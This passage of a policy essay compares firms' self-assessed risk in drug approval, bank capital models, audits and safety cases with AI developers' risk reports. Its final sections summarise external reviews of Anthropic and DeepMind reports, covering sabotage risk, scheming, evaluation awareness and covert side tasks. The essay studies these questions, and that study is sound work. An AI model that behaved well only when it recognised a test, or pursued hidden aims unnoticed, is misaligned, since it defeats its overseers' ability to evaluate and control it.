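Companies must show the FDA all their trials, so its reviews can be used to find what is missing from the journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews with journal articles for twelve antidepressants. The FDA had reviewed 74 trials with 12,564 patients and judged 51% of the trials positive. Of the published trials, 94% looked positive. The results of 23 trials were not published, and another eleven trials that the FDA did not consider positive were published as positive.

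The drugs worked on average, but less well than they appeared to in the journals. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data.

Selective publication also distorted comparisons between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the proportion of unpublished trials ranged from 0% for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Fluoxetine's apparent benefit fell by 10% and nefazodone's by 41% when the FDA's results replaced those from journals. Rankings of antidepressants based on published results therefore partly reflected how willing each company was to publish failures.

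Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the drugs' 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The overstatement of the average benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. The proportional overstatement fell less, from 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller true benefit.

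Two of the other negative trials, both of desvenlafaxine, show why an advance plan matters. The drug failed on the planned analysis in each trial. The published article pooled the two trials and used a different method for patients who had dropped out. Together these changes produced a statistically significant benefit, which pooling alone would not have done. The FDA kept to the planned method and counted both trials as negative.

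Another of the four drugs, vilazodone, succeeded in two trials and failed in five, and its maker published only the two successes. The FDA knew about all seven trials and still approved it. A useless drug has about a 6 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in both of two trials, but about 120 in 10,000 of succeeding in at least two of seven. Each extra attempt therefore makes a fixed threshold easier to pass.

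The company may simply have been searching for the right dose of vilazodone. Both successful trials used 40 mg a day, while most of the failures tested other doses. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the journals and the FDA almost disappeared. But they point out that the FDA approves doses based on which ones succeed, so this check leaves out many of the failures.

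### What preregistration changed

Preregistration means publicly recording a trial's plan before the first patient joins. Leading medical journals made it a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and report the results.

In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 afterwards. It was 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones. Preregistration may not fully explain these differences, because only 12% of the sample came from registered trials and attitudes to secrecy were changing at the same time.

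Registration shows that a trial exists but does not ensure that its results become public. Oostrom found results in the main data for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Enforcement has also been weak. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had not collected the more than $5 billion in potential fines that had built up under the 2007 law.

A trial registry works less well than the FDA's own procedure because it is separate from the journals, which can still reject a trial for having a dull result. The FDA receives the plan, sees the result whatever it is, and makes the decision. Over 300 journals now offer Registered Reports, a format in which editors decide whether to publish based on the question and the method, before the researchers have results. Major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

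### Honest results that shrink

Some drugs disappoint because their early success was luck. Companies take only their most promising phase II drugs into phase III, so those drugs' phase II results tend to overstate how well they work, an effect called the winner's curse.

In 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*. The larger phase 3 trials failed to confirm the drug's effectiveness in fourteen cases, its safety in one, and both in seven. The agency chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. For cancer, a better measure comes from Zia and colleagues (2005), who matched 43 phase 3 trials with earlier phase 2 trials of the same chemotherapy. The share of patients whose tumours responded was lower in 81% of the later trials, with an average drop of about 13 percentage points.

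Sponsors' tendency to continue only with promising drugs also explains much of what might look like manipulation. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani studied results that sponsors reported to the main American registry in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*. Phase III trials produced significant results more often than phase II trials. For large companies, this selection between phases accounted for almost all of the difference.

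For small companies, it left part of the difference unexplained, and the number of their phase III results also jumped just past the significance threshold. A small company may depend on a single drug, so the theory predicts the most shading among small companies. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody has matched those results to particular acts of manipulation.

Requiring statistical significance is itself a way of selecting results. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet et al., 2024) examined 23,551 trials from Cochrane's database and estimated that most were much too small to detect the real effects reliably, and that significant results therefore tended to seriously overstate those effects.

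The size of the overstatement depends on how large the true effect is relative to the trial's standard error, the typical size of its random error. If the true effect equals one standard error, about 17% of trials reach significance in the drug's favour, and those trials overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5 on average. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, 80% of trials reach significance, a rate trial planners often aim for, and the average overstatement is about 13%.

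In Oostrom's data, reported benefits fell slightly around the time of approval, as they would if lucky results had helped drugs to pass. Controlling for a trial's timing relative to approval reduced the sponsorship effect from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations, so luck before approval explains perhaps a fifth of the sponsorship effect in these data.

### What comes to light after approval

Trials of a few thousand patients cannot reveal every harm. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a company testing it on 3,000 patients will see no cases and can truthfully report none.

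*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new medicines. After approval, 71 of them (32%) were subject to a serious safety action, such as a withdrawal, a public safety notice or a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. The first action typically came about four years after approval.

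These actions were more common among medicines that the FDA had approved close to its legal deadline and among those given accelerated approval, which suggests that thinner evidence or a hurried review leads regulators to miss more risks. They do not show that the companies had lied, or even that approval was a mistake, because many drugs with a new warning are still worth taking.

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of these uses, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular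 approval, in some cases based on another surrogate endpoint.

Regular approval may also rely on surrogate endpoints, without the same duty to confirm the benefit. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints.

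### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as data on related drugs or on how the drug works in the body. The agency did so more and more often. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 onwards, the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval was one.

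The agency loosened its expectations further in 2025 with a plan for treatments tailored to very small groups of patients, where randomised trials may be impossible. In February 2026 it changed its general rule, making one trial with confirmatory evidence the default for new products. Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

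They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that companies no longer test substances without a reason to think they might work, that two badly designed trials prove little, and that reviewers can examine one trial more closely than two. A single pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear, when the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or when the first trial has a weakness.

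In June the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft isn't binding, and comments closed on 22 September. In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the February policy. Europe's regulator has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the result is exceptionally compelling. In September, its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

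The protection the second trial gave depends on what share of the drugs entering these trials work. The table below uses an assumed chance of success in each trial of 90% for a drug that works and 2.5% for one that doesn't.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those approved, one trial | Useless drugs among those approved, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
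| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

Most drugs that reach phase III have already shown promise, so the usual case is probably closer to the top row, where the loss is modest. The FDA's draft guidance also covers the other rows. As Arnold & Porter explains, the FDA warns that the usual threshold may be too weak for a single trial of a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and says it may accept a weaker result when there was good reason to expect success. The same trial result would then count for more or less depending on how likely the drug was estimated to work before the trial. If companies can influence that estimate through their choice of confirmatory evidence, some of the temptation to exaggerate will shift to the estimate.

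A second trial can also correct an inflated estimate of the benefit, but only if the agency counts its result whether or not the trial succeeds. Suppose the true effect is two standard errors. A significant trial overstates it by about 39% on average, and so does the average of two trials that must both be significant. If the agency instead averages one significant trial with another that it would have counted whatever the result, the overstatement falls to about 19%.

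### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the parts of this procedure that limit what a company can choose after seeing its results. A developer could file its test plan in advance, including the main outcome, the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure. It would then have to report every test in the plan. Harrow could no longer try ten sets of safeguards on Finch and submit only the best result without the regulator knowing.

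The regulator could also require the raw data, such as complete records of what testers typed and how the model replied, and have its own staff repeat the analysis. Outside researchers employed by the developer would be a poor substitute if the developer kept control of the data. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data independently of the sponsor and its contractors.

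One drug approval rule would need to change for safety cases. A drug company has to show that its product has an effect, so a trial that is too small will probably fail, but Harrow would probably pass with such a trial because it wants to show that Finch has no effect on a novice's ability to build a weapon. If 20% of novices can complete the fourth laboratory stage unaided and 35% can with Finch, the usual statistical test with forty novices in each group would miss the difference about two times in three.

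A non-inferiority trial can remedy this, because the company must rule out a difference larger than a stated margin. If Finch gave no help, Harrow would need about 1,350 novices in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of more than five percentage points. That is an ordinary size for a drug trial but very large for a laboratory exercise.

Other parts of drug regulation depend on a product that stays the same. A pill contains the same molecule ten years after approval, so old trials still apply and other researchers can repeat them. By contrast, an AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards within weeks, and each change makes the earlier tests a less reliable guide to the product on sale.

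Drug trials can also measure outcomes that matter to patients, such as recovery, but no one can run a trial in which the outcome is a biological attack. Harrow's laboratory test is therefore a surrogate endpoint, and no confirmatory trial will follow. Even ordinary harms could come to light too late to affect the decision. The first serious safety action on a new medicine typically took about four years, and Harrow is asking to sell Finch for one year.

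## What happens when firms estimate their own risk or choose their own assessor?

Large banks have been giving regulators their own estimates of risk for nearly twenty years, and researchers can compare those estimates with what happened later. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, known as capital, and riskier loans require more of it. Under the Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, a bank may measure that risk with its own models once a supervisor approves them. If the bank estimates that a borrower is less likely to default, it needs less capital for the loan.

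Letting banks estimate their own risk is a form of threshold approval. A bank gains from a low estimate whatever its rivals report, because capital is expensive and governments bear part of the cost when a large bank fails.

### Loans in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of the rule. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time over about five years, so the same bank held some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that carried a fixed charge. The bank reported a default probability for both but had a reason to understate it only for the first kind.

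The 45 German banks that used models put the average chance of default within a year at 1.8% for the loans where the estimate affected capital and 2.6% for the others. But the first group defaulted more often between 2008 and 2012, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others.

Some firms borrowed from two of these banks, and both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default in the following year. Only one of the two was already using its estimate to set capital for the loan. The estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other banks' estimates for the same firms.

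The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to the borrowers they rated safest. Based on those borrowers' actual default rate, they would have needed €6.10. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates throughout would have raised the capital required for unsecured lending in these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Poor modelling doesn't explain the gap well. The models that supervisors approved first were better than the rest at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Behn and colleagues inferred these interest rates from company accounts, for a much smaller set of loans. The understatement was greatest among the banks with the least capital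 to spare and disappeared among those with the most.

The banks do not seem to have altered the figures for existing loans, since a borrower's estimate did not fall when its loan moved to the new system. The problem was mostly in new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. A loan officer who has doubts about a company's managers can leave them out of the assessment, and the approved model will then produce a low estimate without anyone tampering with it. Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging fraud.

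Supervisors would have struggled to notice the understatement because they had hundreds of models to check, one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. The understatement was smaller for the few borrowers that had an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

### Losses on the trading floor

Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading shares, bonds and currencies. These estimates are easier to check because trading results arrive daily. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If its losses exceed that figure much more often, the figure was too low, however risky or cautious the trading was.

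*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. If a bank's stated figure is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in the calm years before 2007 and 1.52 during the financial crisis. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more such breaches in the next quarter.

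The crisis could have damaged some banks' models and their finances at the same time. To address this, Begley and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them, then compared banks on either side of a threshold in the penalty. Supervisors tolerate four breaches a year. A fifth brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it. It is hard to see why the quality of their models would differ so sharply at that point.

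The penalty is rather weak. Suppose a bank's honest estimate of its ten-day loss is $100 million. The basic rule requires three times that amount in capital, or $300 million, and the multiple rises to four for a bank with ten or more breaches in a year. If the bank states $50 million instead, it will probably breach that figure about thirty times a year, assuming normally distributed results. But even with the higher multiple, it must hold only $200 million, a third less than it should. The higher multiple can't deter understatement on this scale unless the supervisor also makes the bank change its model.

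The delay also helps a bank that is short of capital, because it can understate its risk now and face the consequences later, when raising money may be easier. Begley and colleagues found that the link between low equity and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. An AI developer that needs approval to stay in business might make the same choice.

### Different banks, same borrower

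Before the outcome is known, a regulator can still ask several firms to estimate the same risk. American regulators do this for large loans that several banks share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared fifteen banks' default estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013.

Some banks' risk estimates were consistently below the median for their group, and banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. The estimates of a bank with little capital and one with plenty could differ by as much as a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan, on which its capital requirement depends, by 33%. The gap was wider for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the interest those banks charged, so the banks seem to have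 left out information they had.

The median may itself be too low if the banks share an error. Plosser and Santos also warn that if regulators routinely make such comparisons, a bank may start reporting what it expects the other banks to report. The estimates would then agree more closely, and regulators would learn less from them.

In the German data, Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional understatement for the safest borrowers, while in the American data, Plosser and Santos found more bias for risky ones. Both studies explain their result by the Basel formula, which raises required capital steeply at low default probabilities and more slowly at high ones. A bank therefore has to cut a high probability by more than a low one to get the same saving. Because the formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive by itself. The link between understatement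 and scarce capital, which all three studies found, is better evidence.

### A floor under the banks' own figures

Regulators responded in the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, by setting minimum default probabilities and restricting how banks may build their models. They also limited the total gain from optimism with an output floor. Under this floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formula would give. The European Central Bank also began a review of banks' models, with more than 200 on-site examinations.

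Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's own models give €60 billion, it must use the floor of €72.5 billion, and lowering its estimate to €50 billion would save it nothing more. If its honest estimate is €90 billion, however, it can still gain by lowering that to €72.5 billion. The floor therefore limits extreme optimism, but it also penalizes banks that really are much safer than the formula assumes. If the €60 billion estimate was correct, the bank must hold capital against an extra €12.5 billion of risk-weighted assets.

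Nearly all members of the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes these agreements, had adopted the floor by late 2025, according to the European finance forum Eurofi (2026). The floor has applied in the EU since 1 January 2025, with a longer transition than the one in the agreement, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Britain will phase it in from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2030, according to the consultancy KPMG.

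The United States proposed a different approach in March 2026. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) explains that the proposal has no general 72.5% floor because most of the models for credit and operational risk would be removed. Large banks would keep their own models mainly for trading. A bank cannot gain by understating its risk if it cannot use its own estimate, so CEPS argues that the proposal does not set a precedent for Europe to weaken the floor while keeping the models. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported in May that the plan had no deadline.

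Europeans have nevertheless started to argue about loosening their own output floor. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that Finnish and Dutch supervisors were resisting the French push. One option is to make the temporary relief permanent, which would give banks the largest cut by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). On 1 December a senior French regulator argued that inspections and repairs had already dealt with the unexplained differences between banks' models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

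If that is right, the floor now mostly penalises honest estimates. But the German study found that models could pass a supervisor's examination and still produce figures that were too low once banks used them to set capital. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too.

### When the client picks the assessor

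An outside assessor is an alternative to a formula, but the firm being assessed often chooses and pays the assessor. For example, a company that wants to borrow hires a credit-rating agency to rate its bonds, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating for decades, and politicians called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, expanded from the late 1990s. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared ratings across industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

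Companies shopping for the most favourable of several honest opinions probably explains little of this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all large American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower liked the result, so borrowers choosing the more lenient agency should not have raised the two agencies' average rating. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency facing more competition has less future profit to protect and so less reason to guard its reputation for accuracy.

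In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding. They argue that Fitch won more business in industries that had higher ratings for other reasons. After allowing for such differences between industries, they found no evidence that competition inflated ratings.

Car testing provides more direct evidence. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emission tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so they could do little to compete on price and competed partly on leniency.

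Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust, so competition served customers but harmed the public. The study did not assign competitors to garages at random, and busy areas may differ in ways the data don't capture. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which shows how competition could encourage lenient testing even without bribes.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

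In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether changing who picks and pays the assessor would make reports more honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

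Working with the regulator, the four economists took 473 plants and assigned about half at random to a new system for two years. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could not win work by being lenient.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set higher than plants usually paid.
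- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

The technicians also measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The true figure was 59%, so at least half of the plants had a false report of compliance. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as the theory of shading under a fixed threshold predicts. Some auditors may not have taken a measurement at all, since the usual fee was too low to cover a proper audit.

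Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so their honesty or skill can't explain the difference.

By the end of the experiment, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The official limits and fines had not changed, but once the regulator could believe the reports, a plant with very high emissions had more reason to expect a penalty.

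The four economists introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random allocation alone might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy, and back-checks alone might have failed if plants could still dismiss a strict auditor.

The package depended on measurements that could be repeated. A technician can put a probe in a chimney a week after the auditor did and expect a similar reading. Someone could also repeat part of Harrow's laboratory trial, but could not measure the yearly risk of an attack. For now, the AI companies in the White House accord hire their own auditors, as the plants under Gujarat's old system did.

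### The Nimrod, which had no rival

A safety case can be far too optimistic even when it has no competitor. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most probably because fuel reached a very hot air pipe. All fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

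The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He thought the main cause of the failure was a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

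BAE left open more than 40% of the hazards it had listed and left another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team did not examine the documents properly. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the approval without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations, each of which could assume that another had done the checking.

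The Nimrod was already in service, and no other aircraft was competing for the approval. BAE had a commercial interest in finishing the safety case and the ministry wanted to keep the aircraft flying, but neither had to produce a lower risk figure than a rival. Familiarity with the aircraft, a tight budget and the wish to finish were enough to make the safety case too optimistic.

To address this, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assembling proof of safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. These changes could help an honest but complacent team, but a developer that wanted to hide a hazard could still do so in a short, readable document.

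### What does competition add?

The Nimrod case shows that removing rivals would not make safety cases accurate. The bank studies suggest the same, since a bank saves capital by understating its risk even if every other bank reports its risk accurately. Competition can add a winner's curse to this optimism, because choosing the case with the lowest estimated risk favors cases that underestimate it.

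Behn and colleagues consider whether the winner's curse could explain their results without banks deliberately understating risk. When several banks want to lend to a company, the one that most underestimates the risk can offer the best terms and win the loan. Only the winner reports an estimate to the credit register. The effect would be stronger under the new rule, because a low estimate also reduced the capital the bank needed and so made the loan cheaper to offer. It would appear in new loans but not in old ones, as the understatement in Germany did.

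Selection among honest estimates could also explain the size of the gap. If two banks make honest estimates with typical errors of a factor of 1.8, the lower estimate is about 28% below the truth on average, which is close to the gap that Behn and colleagues found between estimates for the same firm. But a bank that honestly believed a borrower was safe should have charged it less. The banks charged these borrowers as much as or more than others, and the understatement was worst where capital was scarce. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks probably knew of the risk, but cannot rule out that honest selection played some part.

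Competition also changes which firms grow. The German banks that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Regulators intended part of this advantage, having set the new requirements slightly lower to reward banks for investing in better risk management. But part of it came from estimates that were too low, and smaller banks that could not afford the models lost business. Business moved towards banks that could report less risk even though no supervisor had ranked them by stated risk.

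Threshold approval could have the same effect on AI developers. If Harrow passes with an understated risk and therefore spends less on safeguards, it can charge less for Finch than a more careful rival that also passed. Customers would then reward Harrow's optimism by choosing the lower price, even though the regulator treated both applicants alike.

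## What do AI developers' risk assessments show so far?

Outsiders have examined only a few of AI developers' safety documents in depth, most of them from Anthropic. The main reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they might cause catastrophes. Its first such review, published in October 2025, covered an Anthropic report on the risk that two Claude models would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe (METR, 2025). Both organisations revised their drafts several times as METR asked for more evidence.

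No regulator was choosing between applicants in these reviews. But the reviews show how often a developer's reasoning makes a risk look smaller than the evidence justifies, and how much access an outsider needs to notice this.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research, especially AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure Opus 4.6's abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

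METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, lists several faults in the employee survey. The lowest option was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1 in 1,000 would have given the same answer. A heading above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have led people to give lower answers. METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well, because its own experiments with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

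Five of the sixteen employees at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this miscount a significant problem and wrote an updated review expecting Anthropic to correct it.

METR saw no sign that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, although it received only summaries of them. Even without pressure, contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey. Suppose four of the sixteen respondents think the model could replace a researcher, and everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say it could, including 2.4 who misread the question. The follow-up removes those 2.4 and leaves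 3.2. Nobody contacts the 0.8 who think it could but misread the question and said it couldn't, so the final count is a fifth too low.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

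A regulator deciding before release would have lacked much of that later evidence. It would have had to either reject a model that was probably safe or accept an argument that did not support its conclusion. If it had accepted the argument, other developers would have learned that a weak one was enough.

### Right conclusions, weak support

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* had reached a similar verdict in March. Anthropic had put the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR found significant problems with the reasoning about three of the report's eight routes to catastrophe, and with three of the four general claims behind the conclusion.

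METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model could recognise when it was being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse elsewhere. The second was that Anthropic again relied mainly on a small staff survey to judge the limits of the model's abilities. Both weaknesses could have led Anthropic to understate the risk.

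At least one error probably overstated the risk. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed was flawed, and that the model was likely less capable of this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. Anthropic had left part of that information out of its report, so in places the public version understated the case for safety.

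The two organisations came closest to open disagreement in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report and draws on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement fits the theory of shading, which predicts that developers will place themselves just on the safe side of a limit, but honest experts are also most likely to disagree about a model close to a limit.

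Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but said they did not meet the new threshold. The old wording may have been too loose to be useful, but a reader who checked only whether the company had crossed its threshold would miss that it had become harder to cross.

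### Six reviewers and one safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined that case using methods from older safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

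DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way. It then used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

The reviewers first had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case also covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide whether to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

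They then questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. Two faulty software releases caused large losses without anyone at either company having to hide anything. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

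The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, whereas DeepMind was considering deliberate harm, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case undermines one premise of DeepMind's argument, that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had supported that premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

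Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. A decision to release the model would depend on the second claim.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe, so a harsh verdict is unsurprising. They also called the safety case unusually explicit for a public document of its kind, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. A vaguer document would have given them less to criticise. If customers judged developers by the number of published objections, DeepMind would look worse than a rival that had published nothing. Barrett and colleagues warn that such criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases.

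Review is also slow. Harrow wants to sell Finch for a year, and a single round of review at this pace would take up a quarter of that time.

### Four companies and no ranking

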